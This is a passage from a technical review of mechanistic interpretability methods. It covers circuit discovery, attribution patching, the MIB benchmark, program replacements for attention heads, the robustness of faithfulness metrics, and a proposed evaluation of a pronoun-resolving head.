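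$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{original}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} .$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. It matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But on the task where the researchers compared its estimates with exact patching, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects. The method may be good at separating important edges from unimportant ones even if it doesn't measure their effects accurately.

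One reason the estimate can be wrong is that the slope only describes how the loss changes near the original activation. Suppose an edge has an activation of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the loss stays at 0 until the activation falls below 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Patching the edge raises the loss by 1, but the slope at the original activation is zero, so the estimate is zero.

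In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead average the slope over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, if the activation changes in proportion to the blend, five evenly spaced blends give slopes of −2, −2, 0, 0 and 0. The average is −0.8, and the estimated effect is 0.8. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes up to five times as much compute as plain attribution patching, but still far less than one run per edge.

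On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from the new method were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Both methods found mostly the same components as exact patching, so comparing circuits by overlap would not have shown the difference in faithfulness. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because it lacks one connection that the task depends on.

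### A benchmark for finding circuits

By 2025 there were many such methods, and researchers tested them on different tasks with different measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them. Its circuit track covers identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the school science questions in ARC. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

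The benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes, so the researcher's choice of threshold doesn't matter. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, $N$ the full model, $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, and $m$ the logit gap between the right answer and the altered prompt's answer. Then

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk .$$

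A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD means that they behave like the model, including its weaknesses. The two can conflict because a circuit without negative heads may favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. In Gemma-2-2B, the integrated-gradients method reaches a CPR of 3.20 on indirect objects, so on average its circuits favour the right answer about three times as strongly as the model does. Such circuits are useful for locating helpful components, but they describe the model poorly.

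Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients over blended inputs did best on average. In November 2025, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported a public competition on the same benchmark, with eight new methods from three teams. The last row of the table gives one of them, which drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts and keeps a set share of helpful edges. All the figures are CMD, where lower is better:

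| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1-8B | Colour questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

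Information flow routes, Ferrando and Voita's tracing method, never intervenes on the model. On Llama, it did worse than random edges at finding the indirect object circuit. The competition entry led or nearly led on most tasks. It did badly on the colour questions in Llama, but not in Qwen or Gemma, where it scored 0.08 and 0.07. On CPR, the strongest entry averaged the scores from four methods, which raised the result for GPT-2 small on indirect objects from 1.85, for integrated gradients alone, to 2.43.

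Low CMD scores don't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, and scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one. Integrated gradients over inputs scored 0.71, and a variant that blends activations scored 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, worse than guessing. Exact patching measures the effect of each edge precisely, but only one at a time, and removing several together can have a quite different effect.

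A second track of the benchmark tests whether a model takes a particular step. People who add 17 and 25 carry a one, and a model might do the same. If so, something in its activations should represent the carry. Replacing it with the value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best-performing method overall uses such predictions to learn which directions of the residual stream to swap. At the method's best layer, the model's answer matched the prediction 65% of the time in Llama and 35% in Gemma. A similar test for the position of the correct option in ARC questions reached 84% and 88%. Either the carry is harder to find or, quite possibly, these models don't add the way people do.

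### Replacing heads with programs

If someone knows exactly what a head does, they should be able to write a program that does it and put the program in the head's place. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for the attention patterns of BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention on simple stories and showed the strongest weights to a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights, then revised the function once after seeing its errors. The final library has 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about $150.

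They compared the real weights $A$ with the program's weights $\hat{A}$ by

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})} .$$

For the head that put 73% of its weight on "Anna" and spread the other 27% over four words, a program that put everything on "Anna" would score $0.73/1.27 \approx 0.57$ at that position, even though it picks the right word. Hayes and colleagues report average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, and found BERT much harder to fit. However, their appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

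These scores use the best-fitting program in the library for each head. In 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama, that program was written for a different head. This suggests that many programs are generic, and a large share of GPT-2's heads do match programs that attend mainly to the first token.

The best test of the programs is to run the model with their attention weights in place of the heads'. When the researchers replaced the best-fitting 25% of heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT, which is a rise in loss of about 0.15 nats. Replacing 30–40% of heads did not significantly change scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the programs capture almost the whole function of up to 30–40% of heads.

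The control experiments don't support a claim that strong. On the benchmarks, deleting the same heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs, until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Results on a test where a head isn't needed can't show that a program does that head's job. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so the standard error is around 3 points and small losses would go unnoticed.

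Perplexity is better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, this was true only when more than about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5–10% of heads, so the match between program and head matters.

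Another limitation is that the programs set only where a head attends. The original value and output matrices still determine what it copies, so a gender copier and an identity copier with the same attention pattern would get the same program.

Replacing heads during training harms the model far less. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports that replacing 25% of the heads in a 124-million-parameter model raised its final perplexity by only 0.66% when done halfway through training, and by 0.77% when done a quarter of the way through. The rest of the model had time to adapt, as in the pruning experiment of Voita and her coauthors, so these small increases are little evidence of what the original heads would have done.

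### Models built to have readable operations

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, keep most of their weights at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to examine. The size of a circuit in such a model means little unless it is compared with the size in an ordinary model of similar loss, since a weaker model may need a smaller circuit only because it does less. As in GPT-2 small, the circuit also has to work after researchers ablate everything outside it.

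*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) constrains what heads copy instead of how they connect. Each number in a head's value vector must lie between 0 and 1, so one can read it as the absence or presence of a feature. In one version, the model computes two such features, $A$ and $B$, and the head copies $A \times B$ ("A and B") and $A \times (1-B)$ ("A and not B"). Many feed-forward units perform the same operations. During training, a penalty pushes the features towards 0 or 1.

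Unlike Kerce and Fox, Oskin gives benchmark scores, for models with 125 million parameters. LAMBADA tests the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones:

| Model | LAMBADA | BLiMP | ARC (easy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 25.4% | 80.7% | 41.2% |
| Most readable version | 24.7% | 80.6% | 39.4% |
| Highest-scoring version | 26.6% | 81.6% | 39.4% |

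With only one training run per design, most of these differences could be due to chance. After a second pass through the data, the conventional model scored higher than the readable one on both LAMBADA (27.5% to 26.4%) and BLiMP (82.3% to 80.9%). The readable design may perform worse, but the difference seems small.

Readability also improves only partly. In the combined models, only 30–35% of the numbers that heads copy both vary with the text and are clearly near 0 or 1. Another 64–69% barely vary, and these are concentrated in the early layers.

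Oskin illustrates the readable model with the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model continues with "worst". Two of the largest contributions come from a feed-forward unit that promotes superlatives and one that promotes negations. But the superlative unit computes "determiner and not determiner" from two features that both respond to words like "the", which doesn't explain much if nobody can say how the features differ. The conventional model also produced "worst" through a superlative unit and a negative one, and attention contributed little in the readable model. The example is therefore weak evidence that the new heads are easier to understand.

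### What a complete list of operations would contain

A complete list of what a model's heads do would give, for every head, a rule for where it attends, what it copies, and which later components use the result. Each entry would have to hold on ordinary text as well as on the prompts that suggested it, since HeadVis found that the two often give different results.

No model has a complete and accurate list of which heads carry out which operations. Research on the indirect object circuit describes some of GPT-2 small's heads in detail, but only for one kind of sentence. Hayes and colleagues have a program for every head in four models, but many of the programs fit poorly and none covers copying.

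In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) checked all the heads in several models for six attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. He estimates that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. A separate check for induction alone, which compared heads' attention against random target positions, gave about 18% in two Pythia models but 5% to 27% in three larger ones, so the figure doesn't hold for all models.

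Xu's induction labels have causal support. In every model he tested, removing three to six induction heads together damaged the model's ability to continue repeated sequences much more than removing random heads from the same layers did.

In the larger models, at least 70% of heads attend mainly to the first token. Describing most heads this way would be accurate but almost useless, because heads often attend to the first token when the text contains nothing they respond to. Hayes and colleagues note that some of these heads occasionally do something else, and a useful description would have to specify when.

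The entries should also be tested together, because testing them one at a time could miss errors that backup heads conceal. This means replacing all the heads at once with the listed operations, then measuring the loss and task performance. Kerce and Fox's small constrained model would be a good place to try this because it has only 36 heads. In the version with a frozen token stream, heads copy only from the original word embeddings, which should make the copying half of each entry much easier to write.

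## How well circuit and head findings hold up

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether a head's output can make the model carry out the same computation in a different prompt, and none of the heads tested passed. This is a harder test than the three that many researchers would accept as enough to say what a head does: the model gets worse at a task without the head, a probe can read the task from the head's output, and putting the output back repairs the damage.

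### Four properties that can come apart

Quirke studied versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He asked them five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. He distinguishes four properties that a head may have:

| Property | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Necessity | Zero the head and check that right answers lose more probability on this kind of question than on others |
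| Decodability | Train a probe to tell the kind of question, or the operation, from the head's output |
| Same-prompt repair | Zero the head, put its normal output back at some positions, and measure how much of the damage this undoes |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches |

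Qwen's handling of clock-time questions, which ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time, looked like a promising case. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. No other kind of question lost more than 0.486 nats. The top-ranked head, L0H0, mattered while the model was reading the question. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired 6%.

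Quirke then copied L0H0's output from an addition prompt ("after") into a subtraction prompt ("before"). The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, so its probability more than tripled. Without a control, this would look like strong evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

The control used a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target but differed in other ways. There was no new operation to carry over, yet the source prompt's answer gained 1.338 nats. If a patch brings across $c$ nats of general context and $o$ nats of operation, and the two simply add up, then

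$$c + o = 1.209, \qquad c = 1.338, \qquad o = -0.129 .$$

General context therefore accounts for the whole gain. Quirke gives no error bars for these numbers, so the small negative value is probably not meaningful. Patching all five heads gave the same pattern, with a gain of 1.328 compared with 1.600 for the control. Patching made the source answer more likely, but it also did this for answers that made no sense for the question.

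This is less surprising given that L0H0 is in the first layer. A head there receives only word embeddings as input, so its output is a mixture of the prompt's words. Copying that output across a whole prompt also copies much of the other prompt's wording.

Other heads with good repair scores failed in different ways:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Gain for the source answer (nats) |
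| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | 0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | 0.126 |

Only the last head noticeably raised the source answer, by 0.236 nats relative to the correct answer. But a control with the same relation in both prompts (such as "largest") raised it by 0.279 nats.

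The easier tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Probes identified the kind of question from the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds at least as well. Qwen's main arithmetic head, L23H12, was selective by only one measure. Zeroing it lowered the log-probability of right answers more for arithmetic than for any other kind of question. But Quirke's count of wrong answers showed that zeroing it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of answers to another kind of question.

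### What a failed transfer means

A test that nothing passes may be unable to detect success, so Quirke tried it on cases where a transferable state was known to exist. He added a function vector, the compact task code described earlier, to Qwen prompts that didn't specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt included an explicit request for the opposite task. The failed head patches also had to override an explicit request.

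He also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits. In one of the three runs, the model stored the choice of operation compactly in the residual stream. Adding the right vector there switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two runs didn't form such a compact state, so they couldn't test the method. Both successes involved the residual stream, and nobody has yet shown that the method would detect a transferable state in a single head of a large model.

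The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 pairings of model and question type. Quirke also used a direction in the residual stream to try to switch the inner operation in Qwen prompts of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. But the intervention hardly affected the output when switching one way, so that half of the result is weak. These results don't rule out transferable states in other components or models.

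A head can also fail a test because other heads do the same job. If several heads signal subtraction, changing one leaves the others still signalling it. Wang and colleagues reversed GPT-2 small's choice between Mary and John by patching in signals from other sentences, but they patched four S-inhibition heads at once.

Some correct descriptions would also fail the transfer test. In the same circuit, the induction heads write the position of the first "John". If that signal were moved into a sentence with the names in other places, it would point to the wrong word. Transfer is a good test of claims that a head carries a reusable instruction, but a head can have a real function without carrying one.

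### Faithfulness depends on how one measures it

A faithfulness score seems more objective than a label for a head, but it too depends on the experimenter's choices. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scores the same circuit with other reasonable methods:

| Change to the test | Score |
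| --- | --- |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Replace outputs with values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Average the replacement values over more sentences | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

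Ablating connections arguably best matches the original claim, which specified how the heads connect. A score above 100% means the circuit leaves out something that normally restrains the model. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same combination of evaluation choices.

The last row of the table reflects only a difference in arithmetic. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 6 logits on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2 on the same prompts. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $5/7$, or 71%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(50 + 200)/2$, or 125%.

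On some single prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent. The paper treats this spread as a weakness of the circuit, which matches the model on average but not case by case. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless. They define

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| ,$$

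where $Q$ is how far the output moves when the altered prompt is replaced by the original. If the model moves by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.21, $U$ is 20, although the two differ by only 0.20. If they move by 0.9 and 0.6, $U$ is 0.33, although the difference is larger.

Their data fit this explanation. The full model barely responded to most of the prompts with extreme scores, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The extreme scores also appeared when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over dissimilar prompts wasn't the main cause. This is a good reason to divide averages, as Wang and colleagues did, or to report plain differences. The explanation doesn't show why switching from heads to connections changes the score so much.

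Sometimes the ablation method even determines which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers zero its value, which destroys the information, but not if they swap in the value from another input, which changes nothing.

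Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by zeroing activations but searched for it by swapping them, and their search methods appeared to fail. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly once it was defined by swapping and the methods were adjusted to ablate connections. Circuit claims need a precisely stated question because the choice of ablation changes what the circuit includes. Replacing activations with their average over sentences about people shows how GPT-2 chooses between names once it is going to output a name. Replacing them with zero would also include whatever makes it output a name at all.

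### How much discovered circuits vary

Automated searches average each connection's effect over a sample of prompts and keep the connections that score highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result depends on the sample. They compared the sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$ in two circuits with the Jaccard index:

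$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Researchers reran the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets for each task. The average Jaccard index across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

One source of the variation is that a connection matters more on some prompts than on others. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. With the fast estimates used in most searches, it often exceeded the average. When the standard deviation is half the average, though, 100 independent prompts are enough to estimate the average effect to within about 5%. The strongest connections should therefore stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled, while those near the cut-off appear in some samples and not others. Méloux and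 colleagues acknowledge that there may be such a stable core, which their index would not detect because it counts all connections equally.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. When the task was to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of the method found 10 connections and another found 28. Only three were in both circuits, giving an index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of prompts.

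On the Mary and John task, the lowest index was 0.071, from circuits of nine and six connections that shared just one. But every version disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that don't do the task properly can be expected to vary, so this result is little evidence of how much a good circuit would vary.

Better scoring can remove some of the noise. The integrated-gradients method described earlier averages the slope over several blends of two prompts and multiplies by the total change in activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply each slope by the change in activation during that step:

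$$I = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k} \,(a_{k+1}-a_k) ,$$

where $M$ is the output measure, $a$ the activation and $K$ the number of steps. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for three steps and jumps to 1 in the fourth, with slopes of 3, 3, 3 and 1. Integrated gradients gives $10/4 = 2.5$, although the slope was 3 only while the activation stood still. The new method gives 1. In tests on four models, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as before or more, without becoming less faithful.

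Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a sensible check on the search, but a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Several explanations of the same behaviour

More data would reduce sampling noise, but it wouldn't identify the right explanation if several incompatible ones fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

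They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. When they started from the algorithm instead, they still found 159 ways to match the steps of just two candidate algorithms to neurons so that every swap of activations had exactly the predicted effect.

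The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it's unclear which effect would dominate.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. This reply holds as long as the rival explanations agree about the cases people care about. The two accounts of pronoun head H, that it copies gender and that it copies identity, agree on "Anna phoned Tom" but disagree on sentences about Anna and Maria. For a language model, one can usually look for new sentences that separate two rivals, but the "exclusive or" network has only four basic inputs, so there are no new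 cases to try.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Many methods patch one direction within a component's activations, because a component may carry several kinds of information at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$:

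$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

The third unit does the work. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but always stays at 0. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one takes the activations $h'$ from another input and computes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h'-h)\cdot v\big)\,v .$$

Suppose $x = 1$, $x' = 5$ and $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units. The patched activations are $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Replacing the real signal would give the same output, but this patch used the variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second one.

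Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to change the model's choice between Mary and John by reversing the signal about the order of the names. They did this in a feed-forward layer that contributes little to the known circuit, and again in the residual stream. A fall of 100% in the table means that the preference for the right name disappears on average:

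| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the feed-forward layer loses most of its effect when the part of the direction that can't influence the output is removed, and patching the whole layer doesn't reproduce the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running these checks rather than giving up on patching directions.

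Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject a genuine direction. They apply it to the third hidden unit and remove the disconnected part, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction appears to fail the test.

But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and theirs is shorter. Rescaling it gives $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, and the output is then 5, so it passes the test, although they say that rescaling would make the failure worse. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction leaves the same vector, so that direction passes too. The test can't distinguish real from misleading directions in this network because the output depends on only one direction. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small affects the residual stream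 along many directions, so the test can still be informative there.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. They argue that a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers doesn't show where the model represents the order of the names, and shouldn't count as a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so patching one matters if it removes nearly half of the preference, even if it rarely changes the answer. Both sides agree that the model doesn't normally carry the information in this feed-forward layer, but they disagree about whether the patch would have misled a careful researcher.

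The same choice of measure affects claims about heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues trained directions to reverse the signal in single heads of layer 8. Reversing it in any one head changed no answers, and reversing it in two S-inhibition heads together, 8.6 and 8.10, changed fewer than 20%. The researchers conclude that the information is spread over many heads. But they counted only changed answers, and a head that supplies a fifth of the signal would also score 0% on that measure, so the result doesn't show that each head carries nothing.

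Dormant pathways are probably a smaller problem for heads than for feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, a feed-forward layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect its output. A head expands 64 numbers into 768, so no dimensions have to be lost. Part of the head's output could still have no effect on later layers.

### Rewording, retraining and larger models

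The evidence on reworded prompts appears to conflict. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found an average Jaccard index of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased datasets, higher than the average for resampled datasets. They left out subject–verb agreement when paraphrasing, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found almost no overlap between the circuits for some sentence patterns. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

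Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, while Wu and his coauthors found a circuit for each prompt. A dataset that mixes sentence patterns may give a stable average even though no single prompt uses the whole circuit. This matters for editing because a circuit that encourages plural verbs in one sentence can lead the model to favour singular verbs in another, as happened in one case when Wu and his coauthors patched in such a circuit.

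They also checked whether OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers use one circuit for all wordings of a task. As the models became sparser, the circuits for different wordings of the same task overlapped more. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount, so the models may simply have been reusing the same few components for everything.

Retraining a model usually changes which heads perform a given function. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories containing a secret code that the model later had to repeat. The model learned the task in every run and used a few heads to retrieve the code, but those heads differed between runs. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

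Results at larger scale are also mixed. Circuits for the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B were less stable than those for GPT-2 small. Xu found the small groups of necessary induction heads described earlier even in a model with 7 billion total parameters, but his three largest models scored only 1.0–4.8% on the artificial test sequences with all their heads intact. These results therefore show little about how much the models rely on induction in ordinary text. For more complex tasks, he reports that different model families rely on different attention patterns.

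### Claims about a single head

A claim about a head should therefore specify the trained model, the kinds of prompt and the intervention. There is good evidence that L0H0 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct helps with Quirke's clock-time questions, mostly while the model processes the prompt. The claim that L0H0 selects addition isn't supported. A claim about the Dual-Stream design has to hold after retraining, so it should be that some head attends to antecedents, not that L4.H3 does.

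When several heads perform a function together, a claim about that function should describe the group. An engineer may still be able to edit one of the heads usefully without knowing exactly what it computes, even if it fails a transfer test. But the effect must hold for sentence patterns that nobody used to find the head.

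## Designing a full evaluation of one claim about a head

Kerce and Fox write that head L4.H3 "correctly resolves 48.3% of all instances" in their pronoun test. They base this on where the head attends. They didn't disable the head by itself, and they trained the model only once. A fuller evaluation would combine most of the methods described so far, adapted to how this model works.

### A claim that can fail

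The claim "L4.H3 resolves pronouns" doesn't specify which pronouns the head resolves or what the model would do worse without it. A testable version is that, in the 18.5-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, L4.H3 attends to the antecedent of "he" or "she" whenever the earlier text determines it, copies information that identifies the person, and so helps the model predict the next word.

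The claim covers only the next word because this model freezes its token stream, and heads can copy only from that stream. L4.H3 writes its output at "she" to the other stream, so no later head can copy that output to another position. Only one layer of heads comes after L4.H3. At later words, L4.H3's output can affect these heads only by changing how strongly they attend to "she".

The test prompts should therefore make the next word depend on the pronoun. After "Anna was hungry and Tom was tired. She", the model should favour "ate" over "slept", and after the same sentence with "He", it should do the reverse. Before testing any head, one should check that the model can do this:

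$$B = \log\frac{P(\text{ate}\mid\text{She})}{P(\text{slept}\mid\text{She})} - \log\frac{P(\text{ate}\mid\text{He})}{P(\text{slept}\mid\text{He})}$$

If the probabilities of "ate" and "slept" are 0.06 and 0.02 after "She", and 0.02 and 0.04 after "He", then $B$ is 1.79 nats. A model whose predictions don't depend on the pronoun scores zero. Tom should be the hungry one in half the prompts, so that any general association between "she" and eating cancels out. If the average $B$ is close to zero, the model doesn't resolve these pronouns, and neither do any of its heads.

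Several rival accounts could explain the existing result:

- L4.H3 attends to the most recent name.
- It attends to whichever noun stands out, such as the first person mentioned.
- It did best of 36 heads by chance.
- It finds Anna but copies only "female".

Kerce and Fox's example doesn't rule out recency. L4.H3 gave "key" a weight of 0.303 in one order of "a key and a box" and 0.409 in the other. But their labels for which noun came first contradict the sentences they print, so the head may favour either the earlier noun or the later one.

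### The steps and what would refute the claim

Each pair of prompts is identical up to the pronoun. A head gets a pair right if it attends more to Anna than to Tom at "She" and the reverse at "He". A head that follows recency or prominence favours the same name both times, so it gets no pairs right. A head that favours a name at random in each prompt gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

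| Step | What to do | Result that would refute the claim | Rival it removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prompts | Choose the best head on one set of pairs and score it on another | Fewer than half the new pairs right | Recency, prominence, best of 36 by chance |
| Retraining | Repeat the choice and the test in models with new random seeds | No head passes in most runs (refutes only a claim about the design) | An accident of one training run |
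| Split loss | Resample the head's output in new stories and compare the rise in loss after pronouns with the rise elsewhere | The loss rises as much after other words | A head with a general function |
| Ablation | Remove the head, alone and with similar heads, and score $B$ and unrelated tasks | $B$ never falls, or another task suffers as much | Attention that the model doesn't use; general damage |
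| Tracing | Find what the head copies and which later parts use it | It copies gender but not identity | A gender copier |
| Transfer | Test new sentence types, and move the head's output between prompts | The head works only in the original template, or matched controls move the answer as much | A rule tied to one template; general context |
| Ratings | Have people compare stories written with and without the head | Readers notice no difference | A change in loss that readers don't notice |

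The last step is necessary only if the claim is about the quality of generated text, for example that the model writes worse stories without L4.H3 or that the constrained design doesn't make the text worse for readers.

With 200 new pairs, the standard error for a head that chooses at random is about 3 percentage points, so a pass mark of one half is far above chance. The pass mark is arbitrary, however, and the researcher should set it before seeing the results.

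Retraining tests a claim about the design, so the researcher should repeat the whole head-selection procedure in every run. If a suitable head appears in five runs out of five, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is only $0.05^{1/5} \approx 55\%$. Ten out of ten raises the bound to 74%. A claim that the constrained design produces such heads more reliably than an ordinary transformer also needs repeated runs of the ordinary transformer.

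The ablation has to account for the possibility that L3.H5 can substitute for L4.H3, since both heads attended to the right antecedent in the same number of Kerce and Fox's cases. As Kadem and Zheng point out, a widely used definition of faithfulness assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. This model is small enough to check that assumption for all 630 pairs of heads. If removing either L3.H5 or L4.H3 alone lowers $B$ by 0.1 nats but removing both lowers it by 0.9, the claim should be about the pair.

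The unrelated tasks could include closing quotation marks, choosing singular or plural verbs, and repeating a name where there is no pronoun. Random heads from layers 3 and 4 would provide a comparison. Detecting a 2-point drop in accuracy requires roughly 1,200 prompts per task, given the rates of changed answers assumed earlier.

Tracing is unusually easy in this model because L4.H3 can copy only its own 64 of the 384 numbers in each word's embedding. One can begin by comparing those 64 numbers for different names. If they are practically the same for "Anna" and "Maria", the head can't pass on which of the two it attended to.

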